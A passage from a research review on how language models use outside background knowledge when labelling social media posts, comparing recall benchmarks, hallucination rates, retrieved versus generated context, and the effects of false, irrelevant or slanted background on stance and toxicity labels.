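In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) applied the masking to training text, using software to replace most names with placeholders. The resulting small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, could recall almost no facts about named people or places. But with retrieved Wikipedia passages they answered 44.9% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for ordinary models of the same size, and they declined to answer more often (19% against 11%). Such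 a model is appealing for text classification because nearly all its knowledge of a politician would have to come from the prompt, where people can inspect it. But somebody would have to supply every fact, including obvious ones.

### What a fact-check would approve

The statement "Sheryl Crow is an American singer" would pass the checking procedure in the previous section because it is true and well sourced and contains no argument for a label. A checker who asks only whether statements are true will therefore approve facts that could let a model rely on memory instead of the text when it chooses a label.

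The checker also has to ask whether the task permits this kind of fact, and whether the person in the text is really the person in the statement. A team can usually answer the first question once for each variable. If the variable is "occupation given in the text", no statement about anyone's occupation belongs in the prompt, however well sourced, so nobody needs to verify it. Identity needs checking for each post, as the case of the Robert Spencers showed. Checkers need to see the codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) to answer these questions, but they still don't need to see the proposed label.

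Comparing the model's labels with human ones is a weak safeguard, because people take shortcuts too. In the Austrian experiment that Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated with models, human coders had also judged statements more favourably when they carried the Greens' name and less favourably when they carried the Freedom Party's. The Greens' name affected people about half as much as it affected models, and the names of the two centrist parties had no effect on people. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) argues more generally that agreement with human labels is necessary but does not establish what the labels measure. A better test, which Wang and Song recommend, is to include texts that contain a well-known name but no evidence about the variable. Random samples seldom include many such texts.

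### Labels that need an informed reader

The main reply to Wang and Song is that stance, irony and implied hate, unlike occupation, depend on what an informed reader would infer, so removing the reader's knowledge can leave nothing to measure. Burnham's definition of stance, for example, includes the reader's context.

Some codebooks even make the label depend on a fact about the world. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers describe what Reddit comments imply, with the surrounding thread in view. Under their scheme, a flattering claim about a group, such as that white people invented civilization, counts as toxic only if an expert would reject it, so nobody can apply the rule from the text alone. However, Schouten and colleagues found that many apparent disagreements between their annotators were defensible alternative readings, so informed readers may not all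 infer the same thing from a comment.

Supporters of text-only labelling could once point to experiments in which context did not help. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to label the same 250 Wikipedia comments, but showed only one group the previous comment and discussion title. Only 13 labels changed (5.2%), nine of them towards "toxic". The researchers then trained classifiers on a larger collection and measured how often they ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one; guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 75.9% without the previous comment and 73.3% or 74.6% with it, depending on the design. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, rose from 79.3% to 81.9% with the previous comment, but the gain was not statistically significant.

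That is weak evidence against context, because annotators who saw the context marked only 151 of 10,000 comments as toxic, which left about 30 toxic comments in each test. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attributed the result to the small number of comments whose label depended on context.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, reported a much larger drop. BERT's macro F1 was 0.893 on single tweets and about 0.76 when it also received the preceding conversation. The two scores were measured against different labels, the first from annotators who saw only the tweet and the second from annotators who saw the conversation. The tweet-only "abusive" labels correlated more strongly with swearing (0.77, against 0.39 for the labels made with context), which made them easier for a classifier to predict. Brook and Markov cite the drop as a sign that adding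 a lot of context can do more harm than good, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of context. That would require scoring a tweet-only classifier against the labels made with context, a result Menini and colleagues do not report. They still recommended showing annotators the conversation.

Later work was more favourable to using context. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 Reddit replies, such as "Found the short guy!", which seems harmless without the comment above it about height. Context mattered most for replies that oppose hate. Annotators who had not read the previous comment recognized only 26% of the replies that annotators who had read it labelled as opposing hate. Classifiers also did significantly better with the previous comment.

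Current models can still misuse added context. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless news comments that did not contain "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise as conversations went on, while human labels showed a slight fall. Showing Haiku the previous comment increased this distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth.

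### One post under two codebooks

The tweet from Mohammad and colleagues that calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" shows how far the two views differ. The target is Donald Trump. A strict codebook might read, "Give the author's view of the target only if the post expresses it." An inferential one might read, "Give the view that someone who followed the 2016 campaign would infer from the post." Both allow "cannot determine".

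| Background in the prompt | Strict codebook | Inferential codebook |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot determine | Against, if the labeller knows that Trump was a candidate |
| "Trump is running for the Republican nomination" | Cannot determine | Against |

The strict label is right for a study of how often people criticize Trump openly, but in a study of how many people oppose him, it would discard a clear opponent and everyone else who expresses opposition indirectly. Masking the name would make things worse, because "PERSON is the only sane candidate" could be praise for Trump himself.

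The inferential codebook can still rule out labelling from memory. A sensible rule is that the text and the permitted facts together must support the label, and the facts alone must not be enough. The fact that Trump was a candidate is acceptable under this rule, because an annotator still has to read the tweet to learn its author's opinion. The fact that Sheryl Crow is a singer is not acceptable when the label is her occupation, because the annotator could then assign the label without reading the text about her garden.

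A team can test whether a label comes from the post by keeping the background and replacing the post with an uninformative one that names the same person, such as "Jeb Bush is speaking in Iowa tonight". If the classifier still answers "against", the label did not come from the post. Background such as "Most Bush supporters dislike Trump" would be much more likely to fail this test than the fact that Trump was running.

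Neither codebook works if the model doesn't follow its wording, so Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, propose testing a model's basic ability to handle a codebook before measuring its accuracy. A team that can't choose between the two codebooks can record both answers. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), annotators labelled each tweet's stance and then their confidence in that label, and could choose "very confident" only when the stance was explicit in the text. Researchers can use such labels to count open opponents of Trump separately from inferred ones, and readers can see how much of a result depends on what the annotators already knew.

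## How well models know public figures

If a codebook allows outside facts, the team has to find out how many of them the model can already supply. Adding Donald Trump's occupation to a current model's prompt does little except lengthen it, but the model may lack a town councillor's. If the model lacks a fact and its output shows this, someone can search for the answer, but if it guesses, a false statement may end up in the prompt.

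### From single facts to famous subjects

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) measured how well language models recall facts. They turned database entries into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The largest version of BERT did about as well as a conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them.

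A wrong answer on this test doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, found that BERT's first choice for the developer of DirectX was Intel under one wording and Microsoft, the correct answer, under another. Combining several wordings raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%, so a single wording gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. A model can also be right just by guessing a common answer. More than half of the answers about people's native language were "French", and always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scored 22.0%.

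*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models answer questions about popular subjects more accurately. Its 14,000 questions covered people, films, places and other subjects, and it measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. For almost every type of question, models did better on popular subjects. The best GPT-3 model answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month.

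Questions about countries were an exception, probably because a person's name often suggests the answer. A model that has never seen any text about an Italian mayor can still guess from her name that she is Italian. The background it generates about her may then be right about her nationality but wrong about her party, and the correct part makes the rest look more reliable.

Mallen and colleagues also had each model write a background passage before answering. This helped GPT-3 considerably but made little or no difference for the smaller models. Generated knowledge seems to help only when the model already has the facts.

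All these models are now very old, but popularity still matters. Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models, which had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested, failed to recall obscure facts more often than well-known ones. The models in Wang and Song's audit recognized 93–99% of the celebrities tested, which leaves little room for improvement for very famous people. Neither result covers people without a Wikipedia page, such as many local politicians.

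### Errors in biographies

A background statement is usually a sentence or a paragraph, not one missing word. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured errors in text of this kind. They asked models for biographies, split each biography into single claims and had people check the claims against Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported claims / all relevant claims

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true, so the models made somewhat fewer errors than these scores imply.

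The score also doesn't penalize a biography for leaving facts out, because it measures precision and not recall (*OpenFActScore*, 2025). Suppose a tweet makes sense only to someone who knows that a senator resigned over a bribe. A model that writes only "She is an American politician" would score 100% without giving the classifier the fact it needs.

Newer models make far fewer errors, at least the best of them. OpenAI tested seven of its models on the biography prompts without web access, among them GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. Their error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. All seven did worse on biographies than on two sets of prompts about concepts and objects, where no model exceeded 10%. (The 2023 scores came from human checkers, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

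PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, asks for short answers instead. In OpenAI's April 2025 system card, the reasoning model o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated (made up an answer) on 33%. Its predecessor, o1, answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. Techzine reports that o3 makes more claims overall, which produces more correct answers and more false ones, and that OpenAI did not know why. GPT-4.5, a larger model without extended reasoning, hallucinated on 19%.

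These results are from early 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* already lists a successor to o3. They still show that a model can become more knowledgeable and more misleading at the same time, so anyone choosing a model to write background needs measurements of both.

### Why a 59% hallucination rate can mean few errors

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The newer model is much safer for someone who needs background on obscure people.

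AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is the best current source on this habit. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than being wrong. The test reports this figure:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

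The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures only what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly, however many there are.

The firm revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* list 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, and its hallucination rate does not mean that 59% of its facts are wrong.

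We can calculate the overall share of wrong answers for some models. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. The other models in the table took the 2025 version of the test.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions (calculated) |
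|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 version) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives about half as many wrong answers, even though the revised questions are harder.

A low rate isn't a sign of knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions, had the third-lowest rate on the revised test, at 8%. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

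Developers can make a model guess less without reducing its knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the older version of its test and found a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was no lower than Sol's.

To estimate how much generated background will be false, a team needs the hallucination rate and the recall rate together:

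share of false statements ≈ (1 − recall) × guess rate

Suppose a model can recall 99% of the facts needed about presidents and 30% of those about town councillors (both figures are invented). With GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate of 59%, about 0.6% of its statements about presidents would be false, and 41% of those about councillors. With Gemini 4 Argon's guess rate of 4%, the figures would be 0.04% and 2.8%, but the model would give no background for most councillors.

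This assumes that guess rates carry over from professional subjects to people, which nobody has shown. Guess rates may well be higher in practice, because the test's prompt encourages models to decline, while a prompt like Brook and Markov's encourages them to write something by asking for a paragraph of context on every post.

### Where recall is weakest

The evidence on local politicians is mostly indirect. Page views are low for most of them, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that models will guess about facts that appear only once in the training text. In Wang and Song's audit, GPT-5.6 Luna relied less on memory for people who had been famous only briefly, perhaps because it knew less about them. But even those people are far better known than a councillor.

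A person can also be much better known in one language than in another. The mayor of Sarajevo gets far more coverage in Bosnian than in English, and the recall tests above are in English. This difference in coverage may partly explain why Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic's notes helped models catch toxic Balkan-language comments, although the notes described the videos as well as the people in them.

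When people share a name, a model can merge them into one person, an error that checking each claim separately can miss. For example, a model might write that Robert Spencer was an American painter and that he wrote a guide to Iran. Each claim is true of some Robert Spencer, but no single person fits both. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) adds a step to FActScore to address this. Once a biography is split into claims, a language model groups them by the person they seem to describe, and the checker then verifies each group as a whole. This step doesn't catch an accurate paragraph about the wrong person.

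Changes of office are the easiest of these cases to diagnose, because the date is known. The 2026 tests on office holders suggest that a date in the prompt may be enough if the change came before training ended, but that information about a later change has to come from outside the model. General knowledge tests reveal little about either problem. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions were about facts that first became available in 2025, the year of the test.

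New slang is harder for a model than a new minister, because slang often reuses old words. An unfamiliar coinage is at least some sign that the model is missing information. If "soy" has just become an insult, the word gives no such sign, because the model has already learned it as the name of a bean. Singh and colleagues counted how often Gemma 3 requested more context, but not how often it misread a familiar word without requesting any.

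### Faces without names

Memes are harder still, because they often have no caption naming the person pictured. Some systems will not identify anyone from a face, even if they could. In 2023, OpenAI trained the first image-reading version of GPT-4 to refuse such requests. In its published instructions for its 2024 Claude models, Anthropic told them to act as if they were "completely face blind". They could use a name the user supplied, but were not to confirm that it matched the face.

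Restrictions on identifying people are meant to protect privacy. A tool that identifies celebrities can also identify a protester or a stranger on a train, and a mistake could attach an accusation to the wrong person. Because the restriction is a policy choice, a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. The policy also differs between companies and can change with a new release. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not refuse to name the couple in the Bill Cosby meme, but it misidentified them.

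A team that labels memes should therefore test its own model on a few known faces before starting. If the model declines to identify them, somebody has to supply the name from the meme's source, visible text or a person who recognizes the face. The model can then write background as it would for a text post. The team should also count refusals separately from failures to recall, or it will wrongly conclude that the model lacks knowledge of very famous people.

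### Deciding when to search

The cheapest way to decide when to supply background knowledge is by the subject's popularity, which can be checked without querying the model. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of question and retrieved a Wikipedia passage only when the subject fell below it. This worked better than retrieving for every question, partly because retrieved passages sometimes misled large models about popular subjects, and it halved the cost of using GPT-3. A team can apply the same rule to politicians by their page views, but it must first identify who each post is about, and the rule can't help with a post that names nobody. Page views also jump when someone is in the news, so the rule may skip retrieval when the model's knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

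Other methods are designed to detect the model's own uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, *Nature*, 2024) compared several of them across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%.

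| What the method uses | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 70% |
| A small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers | 69% |
| Disagreement in meaning between repeated answers | 79% |

The last method groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how much the answers vary using the entropy formula that Cai and colleagues used for GPT-3. For example, it would count "He lost the primary" and "His party chose someone else" as one answer. This works better than comparing wording, but it requires several runs per post and still misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

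The models in that comparison are several generations old, so current models may score higher. A score of 79% is good enough for deciding which posts to look up first, but not for skipping the search whenever the model seems sure.

Telling the model to decline when unsure takes fewer resources than any of these, and it appears to work well for Gemini 4 Argon. It works much less well for GPT-6.2 Astra, which despite the instruction still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate can suit work with search tools, because it declines questions it can't answer.

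*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, helps explain why a model may give a false answer about a public figure instead of declining. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that they could interpret) that push the model to decline by default. Recognizing a name suppresses these features. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It apparently recognized his name and so did not decline, although it lacked the fact.

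The political equivalent would be an obscure vote by a moderately well-known senator. The name is familiar, so the model describes the vote confidently. A popularity rule would also fail here, because it is based on how well known the senator is rather than how well known the vote is. Signals of this kind are available only to people who can inspect the model's internals, which most users of commercial systems cannot do.

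### Measuring the gap for one task

None of these benchmarks measures how much outside knowledge a team's own posts require. A collection of tweets about presidents and one about council elections could carry the same labels but require very different amounts. The team has to measure this on a random sample of its posts.

For each post, informed annotators would write down any fact that the label depends on, such as "Trump was a candidate". The team would then ask the model about that fact directly, in several wordings and without showing it the post. The team should allow "I don't know" as an answer and record it separately from wrong answers. Finally, the model would label the post twice, once without the verified fact and once with it.

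| The model's answer about the fact | Label without the fact | Label with the fact | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | It knew the fact but didn't use it |
| Wrong or declined | Wrong | Right | It lacked the fact or couldn't recall it |
| Any | Wrong | Wrong | Something other than this fact |
| Any | Right | Wrong | The background did harm |

A single post can end up in a row by chance, so the team should repeat the labelling and look at the totals. It should also run the posts with a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length as the verified fact. If that sentence changes as many labels as the fact does, the knowledge in the fact didn't cause the changes.

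A team can use the counts to calculate the most that outside knowledge could improve accuracy. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts depend on an unstated fact, and the model can recall 90% of those facts. Retrieval can supply missing knowledge for at most 30 posts, raising accuracy by at most three percentage points. If the posts are about local politics and the model recalls only 40%, the limit is 180 posts, or 18 points. In the first case, the team might do better to work on the codebook.

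Published studies of background knowledge rarely report these counts. They give one score with background and one without, and a small gain can mean that the posts needed few facts, that the model already knew them, or that the background was bad. Testing the facts separately would show which explanation is right. A few hundred posts should be enough for a first estimate, if they come from the collection the team intends to label rather than from a list of famous names.

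## Which background helps, and what false background does

Two studies have directly compared retrieved and generated background, and their results seem to conflict. Generated background did better on English posts with implicit hate, while searching the web for words in Indonesian tweets produced the largest gain on sarcasm.

### Two comparisons with different winners

In *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) asked a language model whether posts from *Latent Hatred* were hateful. For retrieved background, they typed the whole post into Google and joined the descriptions of the top five results. For generated background, they asked a model to "extract all the implied meaning" of the post.

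| What the model had | F1, hateful label only |
|---|---|
| The post | 0.593 |
| The post and an instruction to reason step by step | 0.572 |
| The post and Google results | about 0.59–0.60 |
| The post and a generated interpretation | 0.615 |

The paper gives the lead over Google as 2.1%. If that means percentage points, Google scored 0.594, practically the same as no background. If it is a relative figure, like the paper's other percentages, Google scored about 0.602. Either way, this was a weak test of retrieval, because a hateful post makes a poor search query. Interpretations also helped trained classifiers, raising BERT from 0.683 to 0.709 and the larger RoBERTa from 0.733 to 0.742. They made almost no difference on a collection of mostly explicit hate written with emojis (0.873 to 0.875).

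*Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection* (Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono, 2025) defines single words instead. In the web version, a model lists the words in a post that are unfamiliar to it, a Google search finds pages about them, and the model condenses the best passages into short definitions. In the other version, a small program picks out names and the model defines them without a search.

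| Texts | Model | No definitions | From the web | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian tweets | Qwen-3-8B | 51.7 | 61.1 | not tested |
| Indonesian tweets | Llama-3-8B | 47.9 | 48.1 | not tested |
| English tweets | Qwen-3-8B | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| English tweets | Llama-3-8B | 76.1 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Television dialogue | Qwen-3-8B | 64.2 | not tested | 65.6 |
| Television dialogue | Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | not tested | 59.0 |
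| Television dialogue | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3 | not tested | 64.4 |

These are macro F1 scores in points. The gains in the paper's summary are larger. Knowledge from the web added 9.87 points on Indonesian tweets, and the model's own knowledge added 3.29 on English tweets and 4.08 on television dialogue. But the first two figures include the effect of two worked examples in the prompt. Definitions alone added 9.35 points on the Indonesian tweets and only 1.28 on the English ones. The 4.08 is for Llama-3.1, and the same treatment lowered Llama-3's score by 4.5 points.

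The study compared definitions from the web with definitions from a model's memory only on the English tweets, where the scores were within half a point of each other. It therefore doesn't show that web definitions work better for Indonesian, although they probably do for slang that a small model never learned. The study also shows that background helps only if the model can interpret it. Llama-3, which is weaker in Indonesian, gained almost nothing from definitions that helped Qwen.

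The results conflict less than they seem to, because the model needed different information for each kind of post. An Indonesian tweet may contain a word the model can't define, and a dictionary-style definition supplies the meaning. The words in an implicitly hateful English post are usually familiar, but the model has to infer what the writer means by them, and no web page explains that. Lee and colleagues' generated "background" was an interpretation of the post, so their result is weak evidence about whether models or search engines are the better source of facts.

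Search can also find the wrong meaning of a word. Indonesians say "cie" to tease a couple and make them blush. The web version defined it as the Commission Internationale de l'Éclairage, an organization that sets standards for light and color.

For sarcasm, how a prompt directs the model's attention may matter more than added facts. Iskandardinata and colleagues built on a prompt that Lee, Fong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*. Without supplying any outside information, the prompt has the model analyze what the speaker implies, takes for granted and pretends to feel, and then reconsider. GPT-4o scored 83.2 on the English tweets with this prompt, compared with 63.2 in an earlier study with a plain prompt and 52.0 with general step-by-step reasoning. The prompt helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much less (76.7 against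 75.1) and lowered its score on television dialogue.

### When the background contains the answer

An interpretation can raise scores simply by stating the label. To test for this label leakage, Lee, Cho and colleagues hid the post and asked the model to classify the background alone. They used posts that *Latent Hatred* labels as implicit hate and pairs with a human-written version of the implied message.

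| Background | Accuracy with the post | Accuracy without the post |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written implication | 98% | 98% |
| Model-written interpretation | 88% | 78% |

With the human-written implications, the post made no difference. The writers already knew the posts were hateful, and their job was to spell out the hateful message. A researcher who used these implications as background would get an excellent score that no system could match on new posts, because nobody would have written implications for them yet.

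The model wrote its interpretations without knowing the label, and hiding the post lowered accuracy by 10 points. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that model-written interpretations are less biased towards the answer. That is plausible, but every post in the test was hateful, so a classifier that always answered "hateful" would have scored 100%. The test needed harmless posts too. If a model asked for implied meanings also finds hateful ones in harmless posts, the 78% partly reflects a tendency to answer "hateful".

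Even with harmless posts included, a classifier could score well without seeing the post simply because an interpretation usually repeats much of what the post says. The test is more informative for plain facts, such as Trump's candidacy, because a classifier that sees only the fact should do no better than guessing.

### One post, three kinds of bad background

Suppose somebody who is sincerely pleased writes, "Councillor Hale found the money for the library after all." The correct stance towards Hale is "for". Hale and the post are invented, and the labels below are what each statement would make more likely, not test results.

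| Background | Problem | Label it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hale promised in March to keep the library open | None | For |
| The library closed for good in June | Wrong fact | Against, because the post now sounds sarcastic |
| Hale has represented the north ward since 2019 | True but irrelevant | None, though it may distract the model |
| Hale only remembers the library when an election is near | Charged interpretation | Against, because the praise now sounds ironic |

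Each problem needs a different remedy. Looking up the library's opening hours would expose the wrong fact, but no record would show that the sentence about the north ward doesn't belong in the prompt. The remark about elections might be defensible, and a checker could find a source for it in any local paper critical of Hale.

### Wrong facts

Most experiments on false background use factual questions instead of post classification. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first had each model answer a question from memory and explain its answer. They then chose a conflicting answer, such as Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. They used a separate program to check that the passage did support the new answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its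 answer after reading its own explanation, so that only firm answers remained.

Earlier researchers had swapped names in existing passages, producing sentences such as one that placed the Washington Monument in London, "USA's capital". These passages mostly did not change the models' answers. Models' answers matched fluent false passages about 96% of the time, according to a later summary of the results. When the prompt also contained a passage supporting a model's original answer, the model tended to keep that answer.

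The 96% doesn't measure how often the models were fooled, because their own answers were often wrong. GPT-4 missed 49% of the questions in one of the two sets, and the conflicting passage was correct for some of those. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated cases where the passage was correct from cases where the model was. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a document containing the answer, and altered the answer by small and large amounts.

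| Model | Adopted a wrong document when its own answer was right | Adopted a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude accepted corrections as readily as GPT-4o but adopted about half as many errors, so a model can accept correct new information without adopting every false claim. Both were more likely to reject values far from the truth. In one example, where a drug's true maximum daily dose was 30 mg, GPT-4o repeated a document's figure of 45 mg but not one of 300 mg. This is a problem for generated background, because a model that guesses usually writes something plausible.

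Newer models still accept false background by default. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates were about the same for the best-known third of the subjects, at 98.7% for both models.

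A model that answers in line with false background may partly be treating the prompt as a reading exercise, since a sentence followed by a question looks like one. Its answer then doesn't necessarily show that it has accepted the false statement as true. But prompts with background usually look the same, and they present the background as something to rely on.

Two changes made the models more resistant. When they had already answered the question in an earlier turn of the conversation, Claude switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. A warning had a much larger effect. In a test with 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge:

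| Model | Gave the false answer despite the warning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

Adding this warning to every classification prompt would defeat the purpose of supplying background, because a model that follows it would reject true updates along with errors. For example, if a minister resigned after the model's training ended, a true statement naming the successor would contradict what the model learned.

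Models also pass on false information when they write. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn true and false data about Czech and Slovak subjects into text. The text based on false data was almost as faithful to its input as the text based on true data, scoring 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. A different judging model put the gap at three to four times that size, which would still be small. A false database entry is therefore likely to survive if a model rewrites it as a background statement.

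These results agree with Wang and Song's finding that no model chose a remembered label when the text contradicted it. Current models generally follow what is in the prompt, which helps when the prompt contains only the post but does harm when it also contains a mistake.

None of this shows how often a false fact changes a label. The false statement is itself the answer in the question tests, but in classification it is only one step towards the label. A model told that the library closed in June may accept the statement and still label the post about Hale "for" because the post sounds friendly.

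### True but irrelevant facts

An unrelated passage can stop a model from using what it knows. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 experiment that added context to questions six models had answered correctly without it. In over 60% of cases, the models disregarded their correct answers, even when the context was irrelevant. The effect may be smaller in current models, but it is a reason not to assume that extra facts are harmless.

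The best evidence on social media posts comes from Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*. They gave four mid-sized models true information about each tweet's author and compared the labels with those the models chose without it. On American tweets about COVID-19, the author's self-written biography raised macro F1 by an average of 2.7 points, and up to ten of the author's other tweets raised it by 4.5. On tweets about company mergers, the biography lowered it by 4.0 points and the other tweets lowered it by 3.2.

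The difference makes sense because a party slogan in a biography is a clue to what someone thinks of face masks, but not to whether they expect two health insurers to merge. The models apparently failed to ignore such details when they were irrelevant. Length alone doesn't explain the harm, since the losses from adding other tweets did not grow steadily with the amount of text. Nguyen and Kim likewise found no link between the length of the background and the change in accuracy.

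Whether background is relevant also depends on what the label describes. An author's biography may help a classifier guess what the author believes, but a neutral tweet is still neutral whatever its author believes. In the COVID-19 collection, when adding the author's other tweets changed a correct label to a wrong one, the new label was "for" or "against" more than 90% of the time, because the models were labelling the author instead of the tweet.

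### Charged interpretations

Beck and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write two kinds of background: a short description of the target, such as face masks, and an explanation of the target in the context of the particular tweet. The tweet-specific version was worse, although it could mention the event or argument that the tweet's author had in mind. The table shows how many labels each kind corrected and how many it made wrong for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B.

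| Tweets | Description of the target: corrected / spoiled | Explanation for the tweet: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| German, on COVID-19 measures (3,046) | 289 / 175 | 193 / 410 |
| American, on COVID-19 (1,017) | 125 / 65 | 150 / 111 |
| SemEval-2016 (859) | 114 / 73 | 147 / 120 |
| Company mergers (9,263) | 738 / 746 | 680 / 1,321 |

On the SemEval tweets, the explanations corrected more labels than the descriptions did (147 against 114), so they contained useful information, but they also made more correct labels wrong. Most of these labels changed from neutral to a stance, which explains why the damage was so heavy in the German collection, where 80% of the tweets take no side. On the three collections about people and policies, explanations containing words that express a stance caused most of the damage. Averaged over the four models, explanations lowered macro F1 on every collection,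 by 1.0 to 4.1 points, though the models differed widely.

Nguyen and Kim found that Wikipedia text about the target mostly lowered scores, so the success of the plain descriptions is a little surprising. The descriptions were much shorter, and perhaps more neutral, than an encyclopedia entry about a politician.

Nguyen and Kim come closest to testing slant separately from falsehood, because they told GPT-4o mini to slant the Wikipedia text but "be discreet" and leave the facts alone. On the SemEval tweets, plain Wikipedia text lowered the macro F1 of Llama-3.2-3B by 1.1 points, and text slanted against the target lowered it by 27.9. The larger Qwen2.5-32B lost 1.8 and 6.2 points, respectively. Nguyen and Kim do not report checking that the rewriting kept every fact intact, so some errors may have slipped in, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

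Training can reduce the harm that background does. When Nguyen and Kim trained two of their models on labelled tweets together with the background, the average loss of accuracy shrank from 3.3 points to less than half a point. The background still didn't help on average, so the training mostly taught the models to ignore it.

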